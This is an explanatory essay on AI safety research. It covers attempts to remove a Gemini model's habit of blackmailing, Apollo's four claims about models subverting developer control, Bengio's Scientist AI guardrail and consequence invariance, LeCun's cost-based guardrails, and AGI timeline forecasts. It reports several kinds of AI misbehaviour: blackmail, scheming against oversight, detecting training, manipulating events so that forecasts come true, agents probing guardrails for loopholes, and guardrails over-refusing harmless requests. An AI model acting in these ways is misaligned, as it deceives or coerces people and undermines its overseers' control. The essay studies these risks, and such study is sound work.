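Engineers often can't yet predict what will happen when they remove a suspected cause of unsafe behavior, a sign that they don't fully understand the cause. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) tried to rid a Gemini model of habits such as resorting to blackmail in a contrived scenario. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on examples of answers, which in this case another model had written. Replacing that model's answers to a small set of prompts with a different model's removed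 the habit, but deleting the same prompts did not. Engels and Nanda still don't know what in the remaining data carries the habit.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. If researchers could use such measurements to forecast a new model's misbehaviour before training it, the engineering view would look much stronger. Apollo explains in *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) that it moved its main effort toward this kind of research because tests of current models can't show what the next generation will do.

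Baum proposes that if a method is safe, more training should make a system safer. Researchers could test whether existing methods meet this standard by counting unauthorised actions per thousand hours of agent work for successive models, on the same tasks and with equally good monitoring. A raw count would be misleading because companies now run many more agents and look harder for incidents.

Companies have most of the data for this, and outsiders see little of it. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) proposes that, to continue safely, a developer must be able to support four claims about attempts by a model to subvert its developers' control:

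1. Training did not reward such attempts.
2. Strong tests found no tendency towards them.
3. The model never made one while the company was using it internally.
4. People would notice if it reasoned about one.

Published tests mostly address the second claim. Google's accident shows how the fourth claim can fail without any drop in test scores. The first claim is closest to what the two sides disagree about, and OpenAI left that question out of the independent investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

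## Alternative designs meant to be safer

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, told the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours in 2026 that patching misbehaving agents is a game of cat and mouse in which the mouse is growing. He would rather train AI without ever rewarding it for the effects of its outputs. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build such a system. It had $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. LeCun also wants a different design, but his would openly pursue goals.

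### Bengio's Scientist AI

Scientist AI would take a statement and return the probability that it is true, whereas a chatbot continues a conversation. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, for which the system might return 0.05.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) divides the system into a world model, which generates theories to explain observations, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a later version, in which a neural network called the Predictor estimates the probabilities and an Explainer suggests hypotheses worth considering. If somebody asks about a mathematical conjecture, the Explainer might suggest a proof sketch. The Predictor then estimates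 how likely the sketch is to be right and uses that estimate to judge the conjecture.

Bengio's proposal counts as a new training principle among the four depths of novelty. It changes the data and what the training rewards, but the network can be an ordinary transformer, and gradient descent still adjusts its weights.

Bengio thinks language models pick up drives such as self-preservation by imitating human text. Scientist AI would instead be trained with nearly all text labeled as something somebody wrote. Only measurements, proofs, program outputs and the like would count as facts. When the training data contains a claim that the Earth is flat, the Predictor has to explain why somebody wrote it and also estimate the probability that the Earth is flat.

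Suppose ten websites say that a supplement cures colds. The Predictor starts with a 10% probability that it does. If the supplement works, there is a 90% chance that the websites would say so, and if it doesn't, there is still a 60% chance, because they sell it. The probability that it works is then:

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.09 / 0.63 ≈ 14%

A system that imitated the websites would recommend the supplement, but the Predictor treats the websites as weak evidence. Bengio's training aims to produce this kind of calculation, called a Bayesian posterior, for every statement the system might encounter.

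The other change is meant to keep the Predictor from influencing events to make its forecasts come true. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game to be right. An AI that earned rewards for correct forecasts could learn to do the same. The Predictor therefore trains only on a fixed set of past data, and nothing that happens after it gives an answer affects that training run. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence invariance. The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers, as it would forecast anything else, but training never rewards it for preferring one outcome over another.

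### How the guardrail would block an answer

Ordinary software around the Predictor controls which answers are released. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor gives a probability of 55%. Before releasing this figure, the software queries the Predictor for the probability of harm if the user gets the answer and if the user doesn't. It withholds the answer if getting it would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for a probability *p*, by α or more, where α is a set limit.

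LawZero puts the chance of harm after release at 30%. Suppose it would be 1% otherwise, and the designers have set α at 0.1:

- With the answer: ln(0.30/0.70) = −0.85
- Without it: ln(0.01/0.99) = −4.60
- Increase: 3.75

That is far above 0.1, so the user gets no prediction. If the answer had raised the risk only from 1% to 1.05%, the increase would have been about 0.05 and the software would have released the answer.

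Because the guardrail measures increases in risk in log-odds, it can block an answer that adds little risk and allow one that adds much more. An answer that raises the risk from 0.1% to 0.2% adds about 0.69 to the log-odds, and the guardrail blocks it. One that raises the risk from 50% to 52% adds only 0.08, so the guardrail allows it, although the absolute increase is twenty times as large. Small increases can also add up. If 50 answers each add 0.09 and the increases sum, a risk of 1% becomes 48% without any single answer reaching the limit. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem and set a separate limit for the whole run of answers, but they mostly leave how to keep the total within it to future work.

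The same software could check an agent's actions. It would estimate how likely each proposed action is to cause harm, and fall back on a safe alternative when the probability is too high. Designers describe harm in ordinary language, whereas the strictest forms of guaranteed safe AI require a mathematical definition. If a description has several plausible readings, the Predictor is supposed to account for the dangerous ones.

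### What the safety theorem proves

Bengio and colleagues also prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, one whose answers would cause serious harm even with the guardrail in place:

P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

When untrained networks are grouped by their loss, *R* is the largest share of dangerous networks in any one group. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous networks within a group. If *R* is one in a trillion and *C* is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous network is at most one in a billion.

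They expect *R* to be tiny because the harms they have in mind require many coordinated errors. In their example, a Predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot lets it gradually harm 100 users by making 100 wrong safety judgements for each user. If 1% of networks made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They offer this figure only to show scale, since real errors are not independent.

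The proof takes only a few lines if *C* is assumed to be small, so most of the argument is about whether it is. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that not much evil can come from a randomly initialised network. Such a network can't do much good either, but training can still make it skilled at mathematics, so its harmlessness before training doesn't show that it will be harmless afterwards. Comparing only networks with the same loss answers part of this objection, because those networks should predict about equally well. It leaves open whether a network that predicts extremely well tends to contain some goal-directed process, as the evolution analogy would suggest.

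Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden goal would either appear in the Explainer's written hypotheses or cause a pattern of errors that training penalises. They admit that this only partly solves the problem, because the network might encode beliefs that it can't express in words. Nobody can calculate *C* or *R* for a real system. Researchers could refute a claim that *R* is small by finding many dangerous networks with similar losses, but failing to find any would not confirm it.

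*AI and World Models* (2026) objects that using neural networks leaves no workable theory of the world model or the inference engine, and so no way to prove general results about them. This objection is too strong, because the theorem is about the training process and doesn't need a theory of the finished network. For the same reason, though, the theorem can't certify any particular network.

The theorem also does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents built on top of the Predictor. It does not cover the toxin request, because a single wrong estimate could be enough to help a poisoner. Even the honest answer could miss a hazard if the data contains too little information about it.

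### What LawZero has tested

The case for Scientist AI is still almost entirely theoretical. Bengio and colleagues state what the program that labels the data must do, but they have not finished building one, and they leave testing their main assumptions to later work. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced their paper in July, proposes experiments. Later that month, NVIDIA donated computing resources to help train and evaluate the system's core components (LawZero, 2026).

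LawZero's research page describes an experiment on ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion weights. The researchers switched off parts of a model's internal activity, or added noise to it, while the model read a particular sentence. The models could identify that sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes switch off parts of a network during training, so a model might be able to detect that it is being trained. This is another reason to worry about existing methods, but it isn't evidence that Scientist AI works.

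In an interview recorded in April 2026, Bengio agreed that the plan was to start with a "scrappy" version. LawZero would train models with fewer than 10 billion weights from scratch and also retrain larger existing ones, then check whether they had become more honest without losing ability. Retraining is much cheaper, but the mathematical guarantee applies only to a network trained with LawZero's method from the start.

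Wiblin, who conducted the interview, notes that critics doubt the approach would be that technically solid in practice and fear it will arrive too late. He also gave Bengio a good argument for patching. If current practice carries a 50% risk of disaster and simple patches cut it to 10%, a perfect design could reduce the risk by only 10 more percentage points. Bengio answered that people should do both, since his research costs a small fraction of what the companies spend. That seems right as long as his research doesn't take money and researchers away from patching.

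### Can a predictor stay a predictor?

An old objection to AI that only answers questions is that finding good answers requires goal-directed search. A scientist chooses which experiment to run and which idea to pursue next, and a system that can't make these choices may learn more slowly.

Bengio distinguishes predicting as well as possible from available data, which he thinks requires no goals in the world, from deciding what data to collect. A good predictor can estimate how much an experiment would reduce its uncertainty, so software could rank experiments by that estimate and use the guardrail to reject harmful ones. The Predictor could also learn from records of what other agents did and what happened next.

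Bengio's proposal is reasonable in principle, but it gives up reinforcement learning, the method behind much of AI's recent progress. He rules out training a system to achieve things in the world, and he once showed a slide that read "Reinforcement learning is evil." Nobody has shown that training on past data alone can produce an equally capable system.

Users could also write a short program that turns the Predictor into an agent. The program would list a thousand possible actions, use the Predictor to estimate how likely each is to achieve the user's goal, and carry out the one most likely to succeed. Karnofsky's tools had the same weakness.

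Bengio accepts this and now plans to do it himself. His agent would use estimates of how likely an action is to achieve the user's goal and how likely it is to cause harm. But a search for effective actions could also find harmful ones that the guardrail wrongly passes. If the guardrail passes one harmful plan in 1,000 and an agent tries 10,000 harmful plans, about ten get through.

His remedy is to use one network for both jobs and control how it learns them, so that the part that chooses actions never learns to exploit cases where the guardrail is unsure. The network would also estimate how reliable its answers are, and the guardrail would reject actions it was unsure about. He says he can extend the mathematics to such agents, though the July 2026 paper doesn't cover them.

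He also concedes that a guardrail facing a completely adversarial agent is "hopeless". This matters because his first intended product is a guardrail around other companies' agents. LawZero would not control how those agents learn, and an agent that learned from the guardrail's past refusals could look for loopholes. Scientist AI might still be a better monitor than another copy of the agent, because it would at least have been trained differently.

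Somebody could still remove the guardrail altogether. To address this, Bengio wants countries to agree to build advanced AI only in safe ways, not to use it to dominate others, and to share its benefits.

### LeCun's objective-driven architecture

LeCun's design, which he set out in a 2022 paper called *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, is an agent from the start. It works roughly like this:

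1. A perception network turns what the cameras see into an abstract description of the situation.
2. A world model predicts how that description would change after each possible action.
3. Cost functions score the predicted results. Some measure how far the task is from done, and others are guardrails that penalise harm.
4. A planner searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost, and the system carries out the first of them.

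The world model is LeCun's Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, which has a new design and a new training goal. It learns by predicting an abstract description of a hidden part of a video, rather than every pixel in that part.

This design is attractive for safety because its goals are in a known place. An engineer can add a penalty to the cost function, and the planner will use it at once, without retraining. LeCun wants the basic costs hard-wired so that learning can't change them.

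But when a guardrail only adds a penalty to the total, a lower task cost can outweigh it. Suppose a robot is carrying hot soup to a table. The short route has a task cost of 2 and passes close to a child, which the guardrail scores as a danger of 0.5. The long route has a task cost of 6 and no danger.

- If the guardrail has a weight of 5, the short route costs 2 + 5 × 0.5 = 4.5, and the robot takes it.
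- With a weight of 10 it costs 7, so the robot goes the long way.
- If the child is half hidden by a blanket and the guardrail scores the danger as 0.3, the short route costs 5 even with a weight of 10, and the robot takes it again.

Engineers could forbid dangerous routes outright instead of penalising them. This fixes the first case but not the last, because the robot still has to recognise the child. Nobody can define "child" as a formula over pixels, so a network has to learn it from examples, and Hibbard's problem with smiles recurs. The planner makes this problem worse because it searches for low-scoring plans, and some plans score low only because the guardrail is wrong.

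LeCun's design also has a learned critic, which estimates costs further ahead than the planner plans. A hard-wired cost for injury therefore doesn't help much if the critic fails to predict the injury. Steven Byrnes argued in 2023 that LeCun had no convincing proposal for which hard-wired costs would make a powerful system treat people well. This objection seems stronger for general AI than for a kitchen robot, since a burn is much easier to describe than an abuse of political power.

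The planner works on simple tasks. In June 2025 LeCun and colleagues at Meta published V-JEPA 2, which learned from more than a million hours of video and then about 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. Given a picture of the desired result, it controlled arms in two laboratories that were not in its training data and succeeded in 65–80% of attempts to pick up an object and put it somewhere else. It took about 16 seconds to plan each action, compared with about four minutes for a planner that used a video-generating model.

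The planner minimised the distance between the predicted result and the picture, so the experiment tested the planner but not the guardrails. A good test would include a guardrail that the planner could get better results by breaking, and count how often its search finds a way around that guardrail.

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and co-founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), based in Paris. In March 2026 the company raised about $1.03 billion, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said at the time that it was starting with fundamental research and should not be expected to release a product within three months. The funding is ample for testing whether the world model scales, but it is not evidence about whether the guardrails would work.

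### Turning a network into a program

Another way to get a checkable system is to let a neural network find a good strategy and then copy the strategy into an ordinary program. Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama published a small system of this kind, called VIPER, in 2018. Goertzel's Hyperon mixes networks and programs on a much larger scale, but the idea is easier to judge in VIPER.

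VIPER trains a decision tree to choose the same actions as a network that has learned a task by reinforcement learning. The tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "is the ball left of the paddle?" Its training focuses on situations where a wrong move would have serious consequences. The tree is much easier to verify than the network because each path through the tree is a short list of conditions.

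The researchers proved that their tree for a simple version of the video game Pong never loses, and that another tree keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart. In these tasks, the trees performed as well as the networks they copied.

The tasks were tiny, though. The tree received a few numbers, such as the position and speed of the ball, and the rules of the game supplied an exact world model. Nobody knows how to compress a model that can negotiate a contract into a tree that people could check. Such a tree would probably be so large that it would be as hard to understand as the weights.

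### Companies seeking new architectures

Several companies that launched in 2026 also want to replace part of the current methods, mainly because they think those methods are too limited. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, started Ineffable Intelligence to build systems that learn from their own trial and error instead of human text. That is almost the opposite of Bengio's plan. Flapping Airplanes wants to build models that need far less data.

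Jerry Tworek and Rohan Anil founded Core Automation. Tworek worked on reinforcement learning at OpenAI and in 2024 thought it might bring AGI in 2025. *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), a Chinese news report by 机器之心, recounts how he changed his mind. He noticed that researchers train models on tasks much like the tests they use to measure progress, so scores rise faster than usefulness in messier situations. He now thinks the missing ability is continual learning.

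Today's models can hold new information in their context, but they lose it when the context fills up. Developers can retrain the weights, but this takes a lot of data and can damage what the model already knows. Tworek wants an architecture, which could still be based on the transformer, with a built-in way to learn from a few experiences without forgetting.

Anil, who helped lead pretraining for Google's Gemini, complains instead that transformers lack depth. Information passes through a few dozen to about a hundred layers before the model has to produce a token. The model can think for longer only by writing more tokens, each of which gives it another pass through the layers. He regards written reasoning as a patch for this limit.

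Both improvements could make safety harder. If a model keeps learning after release, its weights are no longer the ones the developer tested. If a new architecture can do long reasoning internally, developers lose the written reasoning they now read for signs of misbehaviour. Scientist AI is more promising here, because its Explainer is meant to state hypotheses in ordinary language even when it reasons for a long time.

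### The cost of safer designs and their debt to gradient descent

Researchers call the performance or money that a developer gives up for safety an "alignment tax". CeSIA's *ASI Safety*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, observes that plans for AI that is safe by design accept a higher tax than patches do, and that the plans it covers are far from complete. For the designs here, very little of the tax has a measured value:

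| Design | What gradient descent still does | Known cost |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | Trains the Predictor | About twice the computing power if a full-sized Predictor monitors another model; effect on ability unmeasured |
| LeCun's architecture | Trains perception, the world model and the critic | About 16 seconds of planning per robot action in V-JEPA 2; cost of guardrails unmeasured |
| VIPER | Trains the network that the tree copies | No loss of performance on small control tasks |

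The doubling is Wiblin's rough estimate, which Bengio accepted. Bengio thinks a guardrail could be smaller than the agent it monitors because it only has to predict harm. But each answer needs at least three estimates, one for the question and two for the guardrail, and more if the Explainer generates several hypotheses. Bengio hopes more careful reasoning will make the system better than current models, which would make the design a net benefit despite the overhead.

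Guardrails can also make a system less useful by refusing harmless requests. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a guardrail catches it but also blocks 1% of the harmless ones. It then refuses about 100 harmless requests for each harmful one. Better engineering can lower that number, but for some policies it can't reach zero. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide which is which. If no such algorithm exists, a guard that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many harmless ones. The theorem doesn't show how often this would be a problem in practice.

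All these designs depend on gradient descent, including VIPER, whose final program doesn't contain a network, so none is the replacement for it that MIRI was looking for. Relying on gradient descent makes them cheaper to try. Scientist AI, for example, can reuse the chips, architectures and most of the training software that companies already have. But the dispute about what gradient descent produces also applies to these designs. Bengio's training removes the cause of unwanted goals if they come mainly from imitating people and rewarding outcomes. A different training objective may not be enough if, as Yudkowsky and Soares fear, any sufficiently powerful search over networks tends to produce such goals.

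LawZero could start to test this with small models. It could train a Predictor and an ordinary chatbot of the same size on the same text, then tell each that a grader prefers a particular false answer. A chatbot that has learned to please graders should move towards that answer, while the Predictor's probabilities should not change.

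## Surveys and forecasts of when general AI will arrive

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a study of the field that included a survey of 475 people. In the survey, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. People who doubt existing methods often quote this figure. It does show doubt among experts, but it is weaker evidence for new foundations than it seems.

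### What AAAI's respondents rejected

According to AAAI (2025), 67% of the respondents worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Most therefore had no access to companies' unreleased models and had less to gain than company researchers from believing that AGI was close. Van der Weij highlights in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* that 77% of the respondents prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly.

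Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered the questions about reasoning, and 31% those about AI with a physical body. If a similar proportion answered the questions about AGI, the 76% figure is based on the answers of roughly 150 to 260 people who chose the topic themselves.

The wording matters more than the numbers, though, because respondents might have read "scaling up current AI approaches" differently. Some might have taken it to mean training the same language models on more text with more chips. Someone who rejects only that could easily work at an AI company, since Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind report a fairly broad consensus that it is not enough. Others might have included reinforcement learning, tools, better memory and whatever else developers add, and rejecting all of that comes close to calling for new foundations.

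AAAI interpreted the answers broadly, as doubt about current machine learning paradigms. The Decoder described them as doubt about language models in its headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Each interpretation may be right for some of the respondents.

The timing adds to the confusion, because AAAI's panel worked on the study between summer 2024 and spring 2025, as the first reasoning models came out. The study's chapter on reasoning lists such models among the efforts to overcome the limits of language models. So respondents could have differed on whether OpenAI's o1 was a current approach or the new idea that AI needed.

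AAAI also asked what minimum percentage of symbolic, rule-following techniques human-level reasoning would require, and 61.8% of those who answered said at least half. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* adds that the vast majority of members didn't think neural networks alone would be enough to match human intelligence. The percentages are hard to interpret. When Claude and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, Claude's network was far bigger than the Lean proof checker, but nobody would have trusted the proof without Lean. A respondent could reasonably call that combination 1% symbolic or 50% symbolic.

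### Asking experts for a date

The 76% figure is about whether scaling will work, and contains no dates. For dates, the largest survey is the one that AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, ran in autumn 2023 with 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. It asked about two milestones:

| Milestone | Definition | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
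| High-level machine intelligence | Unaided AI can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2027 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour | For any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers | 2037 | 2116 |

An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the dates that researchers gave AI Impacts for these two milestones are 69 years apart, so they can't have had a settled forecast before the survey. Many of them probably formed an opinion while reading the question, and "occupation" made them think of different things than "task" did.

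Their opinions also change quickly. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the one in the 2022 survey, and ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) warns that because opinions shift this fast, results only a few years old may no longer be valid. The 2023 median estimate of a 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033, reported in 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, already looks odd.

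The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, covers a newer survey. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked its standing panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts on other subjects) about AGI timelines and what might enable or block AGI by 2040. It also repeated a question from summer 2025 about AI's effect on society. Asking the same panel twice shows changes of opinion much better than comparing surveys of different people. This round closed before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July and before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, so it can't show how experts reacted to either.

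The wording of the panel's survey has also caused problems. In 2025 the institute described three scenarios for AI in 2030, and *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objects that even the slowest was nearly AGI. The institute had also asked experts what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, pick each scenario as the closest match. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. This is a forecast of how the panel will vote, which can differ from the probability of rapid progress. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of her colleagues to misjudge it, would also answer 23%. The institute changed its report after the criticism.

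Survey results also depend on who is asked. A 2026 survey covered leaders in AI safety, 59 of whom agreed to share their answers. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* points out that such a group selects for people who are highly concerned about AI and probably, to a lesser extent, for people who expect general AI early, since people rarely devote their careers to preventing something they think is 90 years away.

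### The AI Futures Project's forecasts during 2026

The forecasters who have most visibly changed their minds are at the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In April 2025 they published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. They now revise their forecasts every few months, using three milestones:

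- An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher is the same idea for research. The company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human team in the world with no AI.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is well above general AI as defined at the start, so general AI should arrive no later.

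The AI Futures Project first moved its forecast for full automation of coding about three to five years later in its *AI Futures Model*, published in December 2025, partly because it now expected less help from AI before that point. Newspapers reported this as a retreat. In January 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that their estimates had shifted gradually.

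Then the dates moved earlier, three times:

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Eli Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The last row is more striking than it looks because a Superhuman AI Researcher is the harder milestone. Forecasts from early 2026 are therefore badly out of date, but people still repeat them. For example, in October, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) gave Kokotajlo's current forecast as a date he had supposedly adopted in January.

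AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change mostly to METR's time horizons for software tasks. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of their doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, which raised the implied growth from about 4.5-fold to 8-fold a year.

By August the group had a simpler method that shows how such forecasts work. Take "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, subtract 1, and assume that the remainder doubles at a steady rate. AI Futures Project lists Kokotajlo's median guesses as a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. So:

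- The remainder has to grow from 2 − 1 = 1 to 20 − 1 = 19.
- That takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.
- Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives around May 2028.

The forecast depends heavily on the present uplift, which nobody knows very well. An Anthropic staff survey in April gave an average of 4, which would bring the date forward to autumn 2027. A METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought selection effects had biased these numbers downwards. Starting from 1.04, the same calculation gives spring 2030, two and a half years later.

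Kokotajlo was struck that two other methods, based on time horizons and company revenue, gave basically the same date as this one. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but he had guessed the parameters for all three, and the group admits it may have favoured values that confirmed its existing views.

The biggest influence on the November change was a report in which METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert these figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in their most aggressive model. They now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives before 2028. Both forecasts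 assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

Such an unlikely result means that either the world has sped up or the model was wrong, and the group is still working out where the model went wrong. The estimate could also be off, since METR would not be surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3. At 1.3, with AI's share still at 80%, AI would account for a speed-up of only about 1.2, which would give little reason to move the dates so far.

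Lifland and colleagues also ran several other extrapolations, most of which point to the second half of 2027 and one to mid-2028. At least two of these use Anthropic's reports about its own automation and productivity, and the update as a whole relies on METR's estimate for the same company. If Anthropic's staff overrate how much AI helps them, several of the methods will be wrong together. Kokotajlo and Lifland's history shows how much forecasters depend on shared evidence. A reader of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) complained in August that their forecasts were not converging, although they shared a model and a data set. Three months later, with METR's report as the biggest influence, both expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

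The group checks its old predictions, which is rare in this field. (Yudkowsky's targets of 2005 and 2010 can't be graded as predictions, since he meant them as deadlines.) In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this to about 75%, and in August to 70–90%. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. They also counted misses, such as the prediction that China would have consolidated its AI projects by mid-2026. This is a decent record for 2025 and 2026, but the important part of the scenario comes later and can't be graded yet.

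Two other forecasts will be testable soon. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to make that prediction precise enough to be proved wrong, and considers it unlikely to come true. Voss reports that Tim Dettmers, who works on efficient AI hardware, predicted in December 2025 that progress would stall by 2027. By Dettmers's figures, one generation of Nvidia chips brought 3 times the performance for 1.7 times the power, and the next brought 2.5 times the performance for another 1.7 times the power. Performance per watt therefore rose about 1.8-fold in the first generation and 1.5-fold in the next. Gains in this one input did slow, but developments in 2026 have mostly contradicted his conclusion.

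None of these dates shows whether existing methods are enough. If automated researchers inside a company invent a new architecture in 2027 and it becomes general AI, both Kokotajlo's forecast and AAAI's sceptics will have been right.

### If general AI needs a new paradigm

In May 2026, Scott Alexander argued in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that even if language models can't become AGI, that doesn't mean AGI is far off, though many people assume it does.

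He relies on Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb according to which something that has lasted a number of years will probably last about as long again. Suppose an idea has gone *a* years without a successor of equal weight, and today is a random moment in its reign. The share of the reign that has already passed is then equally likely to be any fraction between 0 and 1. The wait exceeds *t* more years only if that share is below *a*/(*a* + *t*), so:

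P(wait > *t*) = *a*/(*a* + *t*)

The transformer dates from 2017, so *a* = 9. Setting the formula to one half gives *t* = 9, so the median wait for something equally revolutionary is nine years. Setting it to three quarters gives *t* = 9/3 = 3, so there is a 25% chance that it arrives within three years. Modern deep learning dates from about 2010, so *a* = 16, which gives a median of 16 years and a 25th percentile of a little over 5 years.

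Someone who thinks AGI needs an idea as big as the transformer should therefore give about a 25% chance to that idea arriving by 2029. Alexander points out that people who think language models will lead to AGI expect it to take about three to five years anyway.

The argument works against complacency, but the exact numbers depend on the shape of the curve, which nobody knows. Squaring the formula gives another curve that also starts at 100% and falls towards zero. At the start, it doubles the yearly chance of a breakthrough, from about 11% to 22% when *a* = 9. Taking the square root halves it instead:

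| Formula | *a* = 9: 25th percentile | *a* = 9: median | *a* = 16: 25th percentile | *a* = 16: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of *a*/(*a* + *t*) | 7 years | 27 years | 12 years | 48 years |
| *a*/(*a* + *t*) | 3 years | 9 years | 5 years | 16 years |
| Square of *a*/(*a* + *t*) | 1.4 years | 3.7 years | 2.5 years | 6.6 years |

Alexander would lean towards the last row. He calls Lindy's Law "a useful upper bound" because he thinks the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented pace for science and that AI will soon add to it. Someone who thinks researchers have already found the easy ideas would lean towards the first row. Alexander replies that in practice growth in a field roughly cancels this effect. But "upper bound" is a bit strong, since even the unsquared formula gives a 10% chance of waiting more than 81 years for the next advance as important as the transformer.

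The starting date matters at least as much. Alexander's own timeline dates written reasoning to 2024, which makes the median wait for another idea of that size two years. It dates networks with several layers to 1967, which makes the median wait for a replacement 59 years, with a 25th percentile of about 20. The argument is therefore quite strong against LeCun, who wants to keep deep learning and replace the language model. It is much weaker against people who want to replace gradient descent, as MIRI wanted to, because researchers have relied on it for decades.

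The formula also estimates when an equally big idea will arrive, but that idea may not be the one AGI needs. If the next such idea has a 50% chance of being enough, the 25% chance by 2029 drops to about 12.5%, plus a little for the possibility of two breakthroughs in three years.

Alexander expects little delay once somebody has the idea for a new paradigm. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the chips. He also thinks AI companies won't risk a new paradigm while language models keep improving. If progress stops, they will spend a few months trying the alternatives "they already have lying around", then continue from where they left off. So he would forecast AGI by extrapolating from language models, whether or not AGI turns out to be one.

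This seems plausible if the missing piece is something like LeCun's architecture, which has a working prototype and a billion dollars in funding. It seems less plausible if the missing piece is a new theory of optimisation, because nobody has one. MIRI searched for one for about three years and found nothing it wanted to keep pursuing.

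## How the route affects the speed and safety of the transition

Suppose two forecasters agree that general AI will arrive in 2030, but one expects it to come from gradual improvements to language models and the other from a new learning algorithm discovered in 2029. They should prepare differently, because if the second forecaster is right, researchers will have only a year to test safety methods on anything like the final system.

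### Thousands of small insights or a few large ones

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated in a series of blog posts whether one AI project could suddenly outpace the rest of the world. The posts later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that makes tools for making tools. It uses each improved tool to improve the others and keeps the best ones to itself, until its costs are so low that it can enter most industries and win. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

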